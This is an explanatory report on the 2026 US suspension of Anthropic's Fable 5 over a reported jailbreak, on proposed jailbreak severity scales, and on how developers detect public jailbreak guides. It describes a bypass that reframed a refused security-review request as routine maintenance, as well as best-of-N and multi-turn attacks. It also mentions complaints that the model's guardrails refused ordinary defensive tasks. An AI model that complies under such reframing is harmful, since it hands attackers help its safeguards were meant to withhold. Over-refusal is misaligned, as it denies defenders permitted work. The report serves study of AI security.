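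Part of this disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". In the usual sense, coaxing a model past its refusals is a jailbreak even if the answers are harmless. Anthropic at first reserved the word for methods that also defeat the classifiers and give real help with something like a bioweapon. By June 30 it was using the word more broadly, and it classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

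The Amazon report was separate. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were stress-testing Fable 5 that week. They found a way around its safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gives the fullest public description of what they did in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had privately shown her Amazon's paper.

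The researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and added new code in which they had planted more. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they then presented the job as routine maintenance, Fable 5 complied. They turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

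Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This code and the test script may be the same thing, because a script that tests a repair usually has to try the attack that the repair should stop.

Some accounts merge the two claims or leave out the dispute. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* attributes the government's alarm to reports from both Amazon and another researcher, but Anthropic and most of the detailed reporting name only the Amazon report as the trigger for what followed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the bypass as a fact.

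### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that other companies' models worried him too. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

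Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

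Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been available for just over three days.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by the following Tuesday. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier trained to block the technique described in the Amazon report.

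### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X, which Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks also accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*).

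The administration had a reasonable argument. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as dangerous. If researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries presumably could too. Officials did not see rival models as the same kind of threat because they judged that none was as capable as Mythos.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had never declined to resolve the issue. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved the release. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking recalled Anthropic saying at first that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. Both could be honest accounts of the same calls, since saying there is nothing to fix can sound like refusing to fix it.

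Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had not given access to any special capability. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

These comparisons are strong evidence of what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what someone else might get with a better jailbreak, which was what officials feared. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* cites thousands of hours of red teaming, some of it with the US and British governments, in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre later examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they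 were extraordinarily strong.

There is no public evidence that anyone did harm with the technique. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Most of the outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that the researchers had made the kind of request defenders make every day, and that fixing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software. Dozens of experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic had chosen to show Moussouris the paper, but by her account the other signatories hadn't read it, so their letter was better evidence about what AI models in general could already do than about the paper.

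The letter also described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This helped Anthropic's case against the controls but contradicted its claim that Mythos 5 does this work more effectively than any other model. The Amazon tests can't show which description is right, because much weaker models could also do the tasks.

### The demand for complete resistance

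After the shutdown, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, government officials insisted that Anthropic build safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts replied that every current model is open to some kind of jailbreak and that there is no known technical fix. Anthropic had made the same point when it released the model, and it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

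Even if a developer did achieve complete resistance, testing could not prove it. Suppose red teamers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail falls below 5% only when *p* is more than about 3/*n*. After 10,000 straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 in every million attempts. This estimate is also too optimistic, because attackers will think of methods that the testers never tried.

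Blocking more requests reduces the risk, but a model that refused every question about software would be useless to programmers. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer.

The government eventually accepted less than complete resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the company still expects people to find other jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, so that minor ones need not get the same response as dangerous ones.

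### How an export rule stopped a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department combined the letter with the concept of a "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

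Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this covers people who use a chatbot. The deemed-export rule applies to the release of technology or source code, but a user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's files or code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

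The government could argue in reply that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a competitor can ask the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The deemed-export rule weakens this argument because it excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

Legal analysts differed on whether the order had a sound legal basis. Before the letter became public, an analysis in Lawfare found a "facially plausible" legal framework for the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on June 23, a week before the controls ended.

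Even if the letter's legal basis was weak, Anthropic had to comply before disputing it, because the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The order may also harm developers whose models nobody has jailbroken. An administration official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the government's approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Developers can plan for a fixed testing requirement much more easily than for an order that arrives with 90 minutes' notice.

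### What Anthropic lost

The most obvious harm was lost service, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts at 18 days. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access, as did companies using Mythos 5 to defend their software. Anthropic's other models were not affected, so customers could switch to an older Claude.

Dealing with jailbreaks also took staff time. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had transferred people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It did this to prepare for jailbreaks in general and would have done so even if Amazon had found nothing. After the suspension, Anthropic began setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

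Jailbreaks also affect users, because the safeguards against them block some harmless requests. Fortune (2026) reported that in early data at launch, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without handing any request to the older model. But security workers were already joking that Fable 5 wouldn't do basic defensive tasks. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stopped defenders and wasted computing power.

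Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study and respond to jailbreaks. It acknowledges that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. The policy predates the suspension, so it is another burden of defending against jailbreaks in general.

The company also made several commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them.
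- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards built in response.
- It will share its threat intelligence reports before publication.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

Anthropic probably would have agreed to part of the list anyway, because some of it extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation and the company had long called for more government oversight of AI.

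The jailbreak also wasn't the only reason the government acted so harshly. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. According to the White House, the government had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. Still, a developer on better terms with the administration might have been able to patch the same jailbreak quietly.

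### A private report, not a guide

A private report by professional researchers, not a community guide, triggered the shutdown. The researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts, and they gave their findings to the developer. Pliny's public claim was closer to the culture that produces guides, and it seems to have harmed Anthropic much less. The company checked the examples, reviewed recent usage for signs of a real bypass and issued a denial.

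The case therefore doesn't show that a guide can get a model withdrawn, but it does show that how much a jailbreak hurts its developer can depend more on who hears about it than on how many people can use it. The finding reached the Treasury Secretary within days although few people had seen it, whereas thousands of people might copy a prompt from Reddit without any official noticing.

The argument over the report also made the technique public, because Anthropic and Moussouris both described the basic idea to explain why they thought it was harmless. Their descriptions fell short of a guide but made the technique much easier to discover. The model was offline at the time and returned with the new classifier in place.

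A guide could still cause a similar crisis if it worked on a model that a government already feared. The guide would be harder to handle in one respect, because readers could start using it before the developer could fix the vulnerability.

### Customers and investors

Businesses that build on a model can lose access to it because of a jailbreak they had nothing to do with. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it was suspended. They had used it for three days at most, so few could have come to depend on it. A suspension after a year would probably do much more damage, because companies would have built products around the model by then.

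The loss of access also gave foreign customers a reason to consider other suppliers. Nolan reports renewed calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning AI systems that a country controls itself. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". It is unclear whether any customers left Anthropic as a result.

Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. This loss followed the earlier contract dispute and did not come from the jailbreak.

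The suspension came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The forecasting company FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's valuation after 90 days was about $627 billion while the controls were in force and about $720 billion once the government had lifted them. Its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These forecasts suggest that the suspension mainly made a very bad outcome more likely.

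Anthropic's accounts don't isolate the cost either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing before its share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that growth slowed in the third quarter. The 18 days offline fell in the second quarter, so lost sales on those days can't explain the slowdown, although customers who left or held back afterwards might have contributed. Cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, which included the suspension.

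The filing treats such events as a continuing risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that government actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that describes its products this way can expect officials to take reports of even a minor jailbreak seriously.

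## How do developers grade a jailbreak's severity?

Developers have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have to decide which are serious enough to act on. Users' votes don't help much with either decision, because the danger depends on what an attacker could do with the model's answer. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the government and Anthropic had no shared way to describe the jailbreak's severity. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded from the episode that the AI industry lacks a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

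In July, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the scale it had begun developing with other companies. The idea comes from ordinary software security.

### How security teams score software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access they need first and how much damage they could do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CVSS with giving software vendors, security teams and regulators a common reference point for nearly two decades.

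CVSS has been less useful for deciding what to fix first. The basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether a particular organization's systems are exposed to it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and uses a decision framework instead.

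Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organizations that use it can address the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

Anthropic wants its scale mainly for the job CVSS does well, which is to let developers and governments discuss severity in consistent terms.

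### Five levels and four axes

The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1, and a developer should deal with it first, even if many minor reports have to wait.

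An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes to determine its severity level. The first two cover what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
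| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or almost as easy to find as if it were |

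To grade capability gain, Anthropic considers whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a novice. For ease of weaponization, it considers how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. Hacking and prompting are different skills, so a jailbreak could require a very experienced prompter and still produce output that would help a professional hacker.

The capability gain score also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities, but only three are real and only an expert can tell which, Anthropic would lower the score because the attacker still needs expert judgement.

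Anthropic uses the same comparison with existing tools to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. The model's classifiers are meant to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic considers searches for easier-to-find ones low-risk, although the classifiers block many of them as part of the safety margin.

### How the scores combine

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. Adding makes sense if each extra point, on any axis, multiplies the danger by roughly the same factor. Call that factor *r* and the four scores *g*, *b*, *w* and *d*. The danger is then proportional to

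*r*^*g* × *r*^*b* × *r*^*w* × *r*^*d* = *r*^(*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*)

Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". One way to read this is that it works like the Richter scale for earthquakes, where each extra point means ten times the ground movement.

On this reading, a score of 0 multiplies the danger by 1, so it doesn't cancel the other scores. A famous prompt that works on every kind of request, needs no skill and is all over Reddit would therefore score high on three axes and might be rated as serious, even if it got only information that any search engine would find. To avoid this, Anthropic stops scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

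The other axes have no such rule and don't seem to need one. A technique that only one person knows is still dangerous because it may leak or someone else may discover it.

The initial level is a floor. Assessors can raise it if they think the scores understate the real risk, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A particular output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
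- The developer has no fix in the near term, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed problems.

The first of these addresses a weakness in adding up the scores. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0 for breadth, even if half the world's servers have that vulnerability.

The ban on lowering a level is sensible when a developer is grading a jailbreak of its own model, because bad publicity gives it a reason to find mitigating circumstances after scoring. But the rule doesn't stop the developer from scoring too low in the first place, and a zero for capability gain ends the assessment before the later stages.

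### The same flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j. Many Java programs use Log4j, a free tool, to keep logs. According to *Log4shell*, researchers discovered in December 2021 that specially written text could make Log4j contact an outside server and run whatever code the server sent back. An attacker could therefore take over a computer by getting it to log that text.

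Anthropic grades a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw differently depending on the date, even though the model does the same thing each time. In December 2021, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could have found the flaw, so the jailbreak is severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would provide no capability gain and would be graded CJS-0.

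It seems odd that a jailbreak that found Log4Shell would count as harmless on Anthropic's scale, given the scores for the flaw itself. Log4Shell has a CVSS score of 10, the maximum. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* gives its EPSS score in February 2024, more than two years after its discovery, as 0.976, higher than 99.998% of all published flaws. That score means attackers were almost certain to exploit Log4Shell in the following month.

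Software severity scores and ratings based on capability gain can both be right because they measure different things. Log4Shell remains dangerous to anyone who hasn't patched it, but an attacker doesn't need a jailbroken model to exploit it. A government worried about hospital computers should look at the software scores, but it needs something like capability gain to decide whether an AI model has made attackers more capable.

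### What publishing a guide does to the grade

A technique gets the full discoverability score if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes an intermediate score for techniques that a red team could find with standard effort.

Posting a guide can therefore quickly raise a jailbreak's grade, even though the model hasn't changed. The way the guide presents the technique may raise the grade further, because ease of weaponization measures how much work remains once the attacker has the recipe. A tested text to paste, with advice on what to do after a refusal, leaves less to work out than a rough description of the idea. Capability gain and breadth stay the same because they depend on what the model can do and how widely the technique works.

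Anthropic's examples show how much the other axes matter. According to Mitchell, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 when it comes from ordinary tutorials, because it gives attackers nothing new even though it is public.

The two sides in the argument over the Amazon report would probably have disagreed about the capability gain score. Using the scale wouldn't have settled whether to score what the researchers obtained or what someone else might obtain later, but it would have made clear what they disagreed about.

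A jailbreak's grade depends on how widely people know the technique, so developers have to update the grade as the technique spreads. A jailbreak that seemed minor when it was reported privately may need a new grade days later if somebody has posted the method on Discord.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the system grades capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. Anthropic's draft also has an axis for capability gains, and its breadth and ease of weaponization axes closely resemble the other two.

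Discoverability isn't among the three criteria listed. This is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it, because a brief description may omit a criterion and "easy to deploy" could include easy to obtain. If the Forum did drop it, publishing a guide would no longer by itself raise a jailbreak's severity grade.

Discoverability could reasonably be graded separately, because the number of people who know a technique can change in an hour, while the other three qualities usually change more slowly. CVSS similarly has a basic score for the flaw and an optional adjustment for whether working attack code is in circulation. But a developer deciding what to fix immediately needs to know whether the method is on sites like Reddit, and people often ignore optional adjustments. Resilient Cyber notes that many organizations relied on basic CVSS scores for years without adding the missing context.

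### Who assigns the grade

Developers that score their own models' failures have an interest in low scores, and outside testers already complain about this. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that the developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding.

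FAR.AI has its own interest here, since testers want developers to take their findings seriously. But the complaint is about who decides a jailbreak's severity, and a published scale would only partly address that. An outside tester could use the criteria to argue that a score is too low, which is harder when a company just calls a jailbreak "minor", but the company could still reject the argument.

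Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, called AIVSS. The founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member, so its recommendation is not neutral. Moving the work from Anthropic to the Frontier Model Forum brings in more companies, but their own models would still be the ones graded.

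A more modest remedy is to have a second organization grade the jailbreak too. Anthropic already does something similar for ordinary software flaws. Its public ledger of vulnerabilities that its models have found in other people's code shows two severity ratings for a reported flaw, one from Claude and one from an outside firm, so readers can see where they differ. Doing the same for jailbreaks would make it much harder for a developer to get away with an implausible severity score of zero. It would also require sharing the technique with another organization, which slightly increases the chance of a leak.

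### A baseline that keeps moving

Capability gain compares a jailbreak with the available alternatives, which improve quickly. In July Anthropic said one reason it blocked Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically was that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a security patch. By November the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could do this for Firefox. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which it used patches that hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

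A jailbreak that got the same kind of exploit out of a closed model would now score lower on capability gain than in July. But as Mitchell explains, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs, so a jailbreak that produced the exploits for $10 each might still score above zero.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses the same difficulty in assessing whole models. A fixed baseline keeps standards clear and consistent, but a careful developer may hold back a model while its competitors release similar ones with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline reflects what attackers can do, but allows "risk creep", in which each increase in risk looks small but the total keeps growing.

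This creep can add up to a large increase. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten models come out one after another, and a jailbreak of each gives attackers 20% more help than a jailbreak of the one before. Each jailbreak looks like a small gain, but by the tenth, attackers get about six times as much help as they did at the start (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2).

The Frontier Model Forum left the choice of baseline open in 2025. The moving baseline seems better for grading a single jailbreak, because blocking a technique achieves little if attackers can get the same help from a free model. But that baseline is a poor way to judge whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous, so developers need a separate measure for that, such as the fixed capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every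 member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for these threats can be hard to set and evaluate.

### What a total can hide

Two very different jailbreaks can have the same total, as these invented scores show:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
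| Jailbreak B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose only a trusted reporter knows about jailbreak A, which gives expert-level help with one attack, while anyone can find jailbreak B, which gives a little help with several. The developer has some time to build a proper fix for A but should probably block B at once, even if the first fix is crude.

Adding the scores also assumes that a point on one axis adds as much danger as a point on another. Nobody has shown that making a technique public adds about as much danger as an extra point of capability gain. Checking this would require records of many jailbreaks and the harm that followed, and few such records exist.

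The simplest remedy is to publish all four scores with the level. CVSS scores already come with a short code that lists the rating on each criterion. Assessors can also raise the level of a jailbreak like Jailbreak A at their discretion. A single number is still useful for a quick conversation between a company and a government, as long as both look at the individual scores before deciding what to do.

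The four axes also don't cover whether anyone has used the jailbreak in an attack, a gap that EPSS partly fills for software. They don't account for where the model is running either. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak could do far more damage with a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems than with a customer service chatbot. A developer often can't know how each customer has set up the model, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, judging by what happened with CVSS.

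### Harms outside cybersecurity

Anthropic's scale covers only cyber risk, so a guide for making fake nudes of real women would get no grade. The company's cybersecurity classifiers also leave out fraud and scams that don't involve malware, though other classifiers block some of these.

Simply extending the scale to such images would not work well. Tools for making them already exist, so an assessor might give a jailbreak for them little or no score for capability gain and consider nothing else. The grade would then leave out the harm of making abuse easier, as in the Grok case.

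Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, partly because assessors can test the baseline directly, which they couldn't safely do for a biological weapon. They can give the same code to a scanner, an open-weight model and the jailbroken model, and compare the results.

Other organizations grade jailbreaks or safeguards in more fields. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for paying people who find weaknesses in AI models, rates jailbreak tactics from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* includes a test for answers about anthrax, and an answer must score at least 70% to be accepted for a bounty. The test checks for particular kinds of technical detail, which is easier than checking that the details are correct. The 0-to-10 score also does not include capability gain or discoverability, so a tactic that draws out widely published information could score highly.

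FAR.AI grades models instead of individual jailbreaks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A cost in dollars is easier to compare across fields than a sum of four scores, and this one was measured by an outside organization. But it describes the strength of a model's safeguards, so a developer with twenty jailbreak reports for the same model would still have to decide which to fix first.

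## How do developers notice that a guide is in use?

A jailbreak becomes more serious once its method is public, so a developer needs to know when that has happened. A guide is more likely to be in use if unrelated accounts send the same prompt, or if a copy of the prompt appears on a site where people share jailbreaks. A jailbreak from one user isn't enough evidence, because that person may have invented it.

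### Warnings from the developer's own systems

Live classifiers usually give the earliest warning because they work during the conversation. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors activity inside the model. If that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the response while a separate check runs.

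A live classifier has to be quick because someone is waiting for the answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes more powerful classifiers that analyse conversations afterwards, partly to find jailbreaks that people are using and to estimate how often they discover new ones. Anthropic also planned to test these classifiers on the traffic of people it pays to attack its models. It knows that those accounts contain jailbreaks, so it can count the ones its monitoring misses, which it can't do with ordinary traffic.

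Human investigators look for what the automated systems miss, work that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) calls a safety net. One of their tools, which Anthropic introduced in *Clio* (2024), finds patterns across many conversations while protecting users' privacy. The company has used it to identify coordinated abuse and to look for unexpected problems after launching new capabilities.

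Some attacks are visible only when a developer compares many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. OpenAI's plans for Astra also cover users who split a harmful project into permissible steps and spread them over several accounts.

The companies give less detail about how they link accounts that send similar text. OpenAI says its detection tools include blocklists and hash matching, which compares short digital fingerprints of content, but it doesn't say whether it uses either on jailbreak prompts.

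### Warnings from outside

Anthropic has said that by May 2025 it was paying threat intelligence companies to search public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The companies also looked for leaked API keys, especially from organizations that Anthropic had exempted from its classifiers.

Someone at OpenAI probably reads the forums, but this is only an inference. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a round-the-clock programme for investigating new jailbreak findings but doesn't mention forums as a source. Some users have assumed that developers read forums, including those who asked each other to keep the "Anarchy" prompts off public platforms.

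Testers can warn a developer before a method spreads. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in the weapons fields. It also planned to check whether such jailbreaks were selling for more on the black market, which would give finders a reason to sell them instead of reporting them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes similar help from government testers in the United States and Britain.

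Four private red-teaming companies tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its internal testers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' private policies.

Companies also warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, which its members could use to exchange jailbreaks. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared repositories of jailbreaks. Because a jailbreak often works on more than one model, a company that finds one in its logs can warn others before anyone tries it on their models.

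This network doesn't include every developer. In June, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named six member companies, which didn't include xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum has said it intends to try sharing with non-members.

With all these sources in place, Anthropic predicted in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available at most 10 to 20% of the time. This prediction covered only jailbreaks that get answers to the weapons questions Anthropic's classifiers were built to block.

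### Why copied prompts stand out

A guide may lead thousands of people to paste the same text, each adding a different question. The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens. If the shared text is that long and each question adds 20 tokens, about 97% of each request is identical across users.

Identical text can have an innocent cause, such as an app that puts the same instructions before every user's question. Jailbreak templates also tend to have recognizable wording. To prepare its data, *JailbreaksOverTime* searched part of Shen and colleagues' collection for phrases common in universal jailbreaks, which turned up 318 likely examples, 223 of them confirmed by hand. The other 30% were false leads, even though the collection had already labelled them as jailbreaks.

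Rewording a prompt makes copies of it harder to find. Changing one letter defeats an exact fingerprint, although a similarity measure would still match the two texts. If users ask a chatbot to rewrite the whole prompt, little of the wording may remain even though the trick is the same. A classifier trained to detect the general pattern may still recognize the trick, but a broader pattern is also more likely to match harmless requests.

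Private sharing leaves fewer copies and no forum post for developers to find. Anthropic argues that it also limits the danger, because a seller with few customers is unlikely to reach someone who is building a weapon, and each added customer might report the jailbreak for a reward. This argument is reasonable for a weapons project that needs weeks or months of help. It is much weaker for fake nudes or fraud, because a few answers may be enough and Anthropic's weapons bounty offered no reward for reporting those uses.

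Conversations spread over many turns are also difficult to monitor because no single message needs to contain a recognizable jailbreak. A guide based on gradual escalation may tell the reader what to achieve at each stage and leave the wording to them. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can seem harmless until someone reads the rest of the conversation, or the user's other conversations. For Astra, it expanded the context its monitoring covers for high-risk users. Analysing that much text for everyone would presumably cost a lot more.

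### Testing old detectors on new jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. Its data cover February to December 2023 and contain about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation of how users choose prompts on Jailbreak Chat. Most of the rest came from Shen and colleagues' collection, with more than 1,000 explicit role-play stories removed because they couldn't be reused with other questions. The harmless requests came from real chatbot logs.

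Most of the jailbreaks had a blank for the user's question. The researchers filled each blank with a different harmful question so that a detector couldn't succeed just by memorizing the questions.

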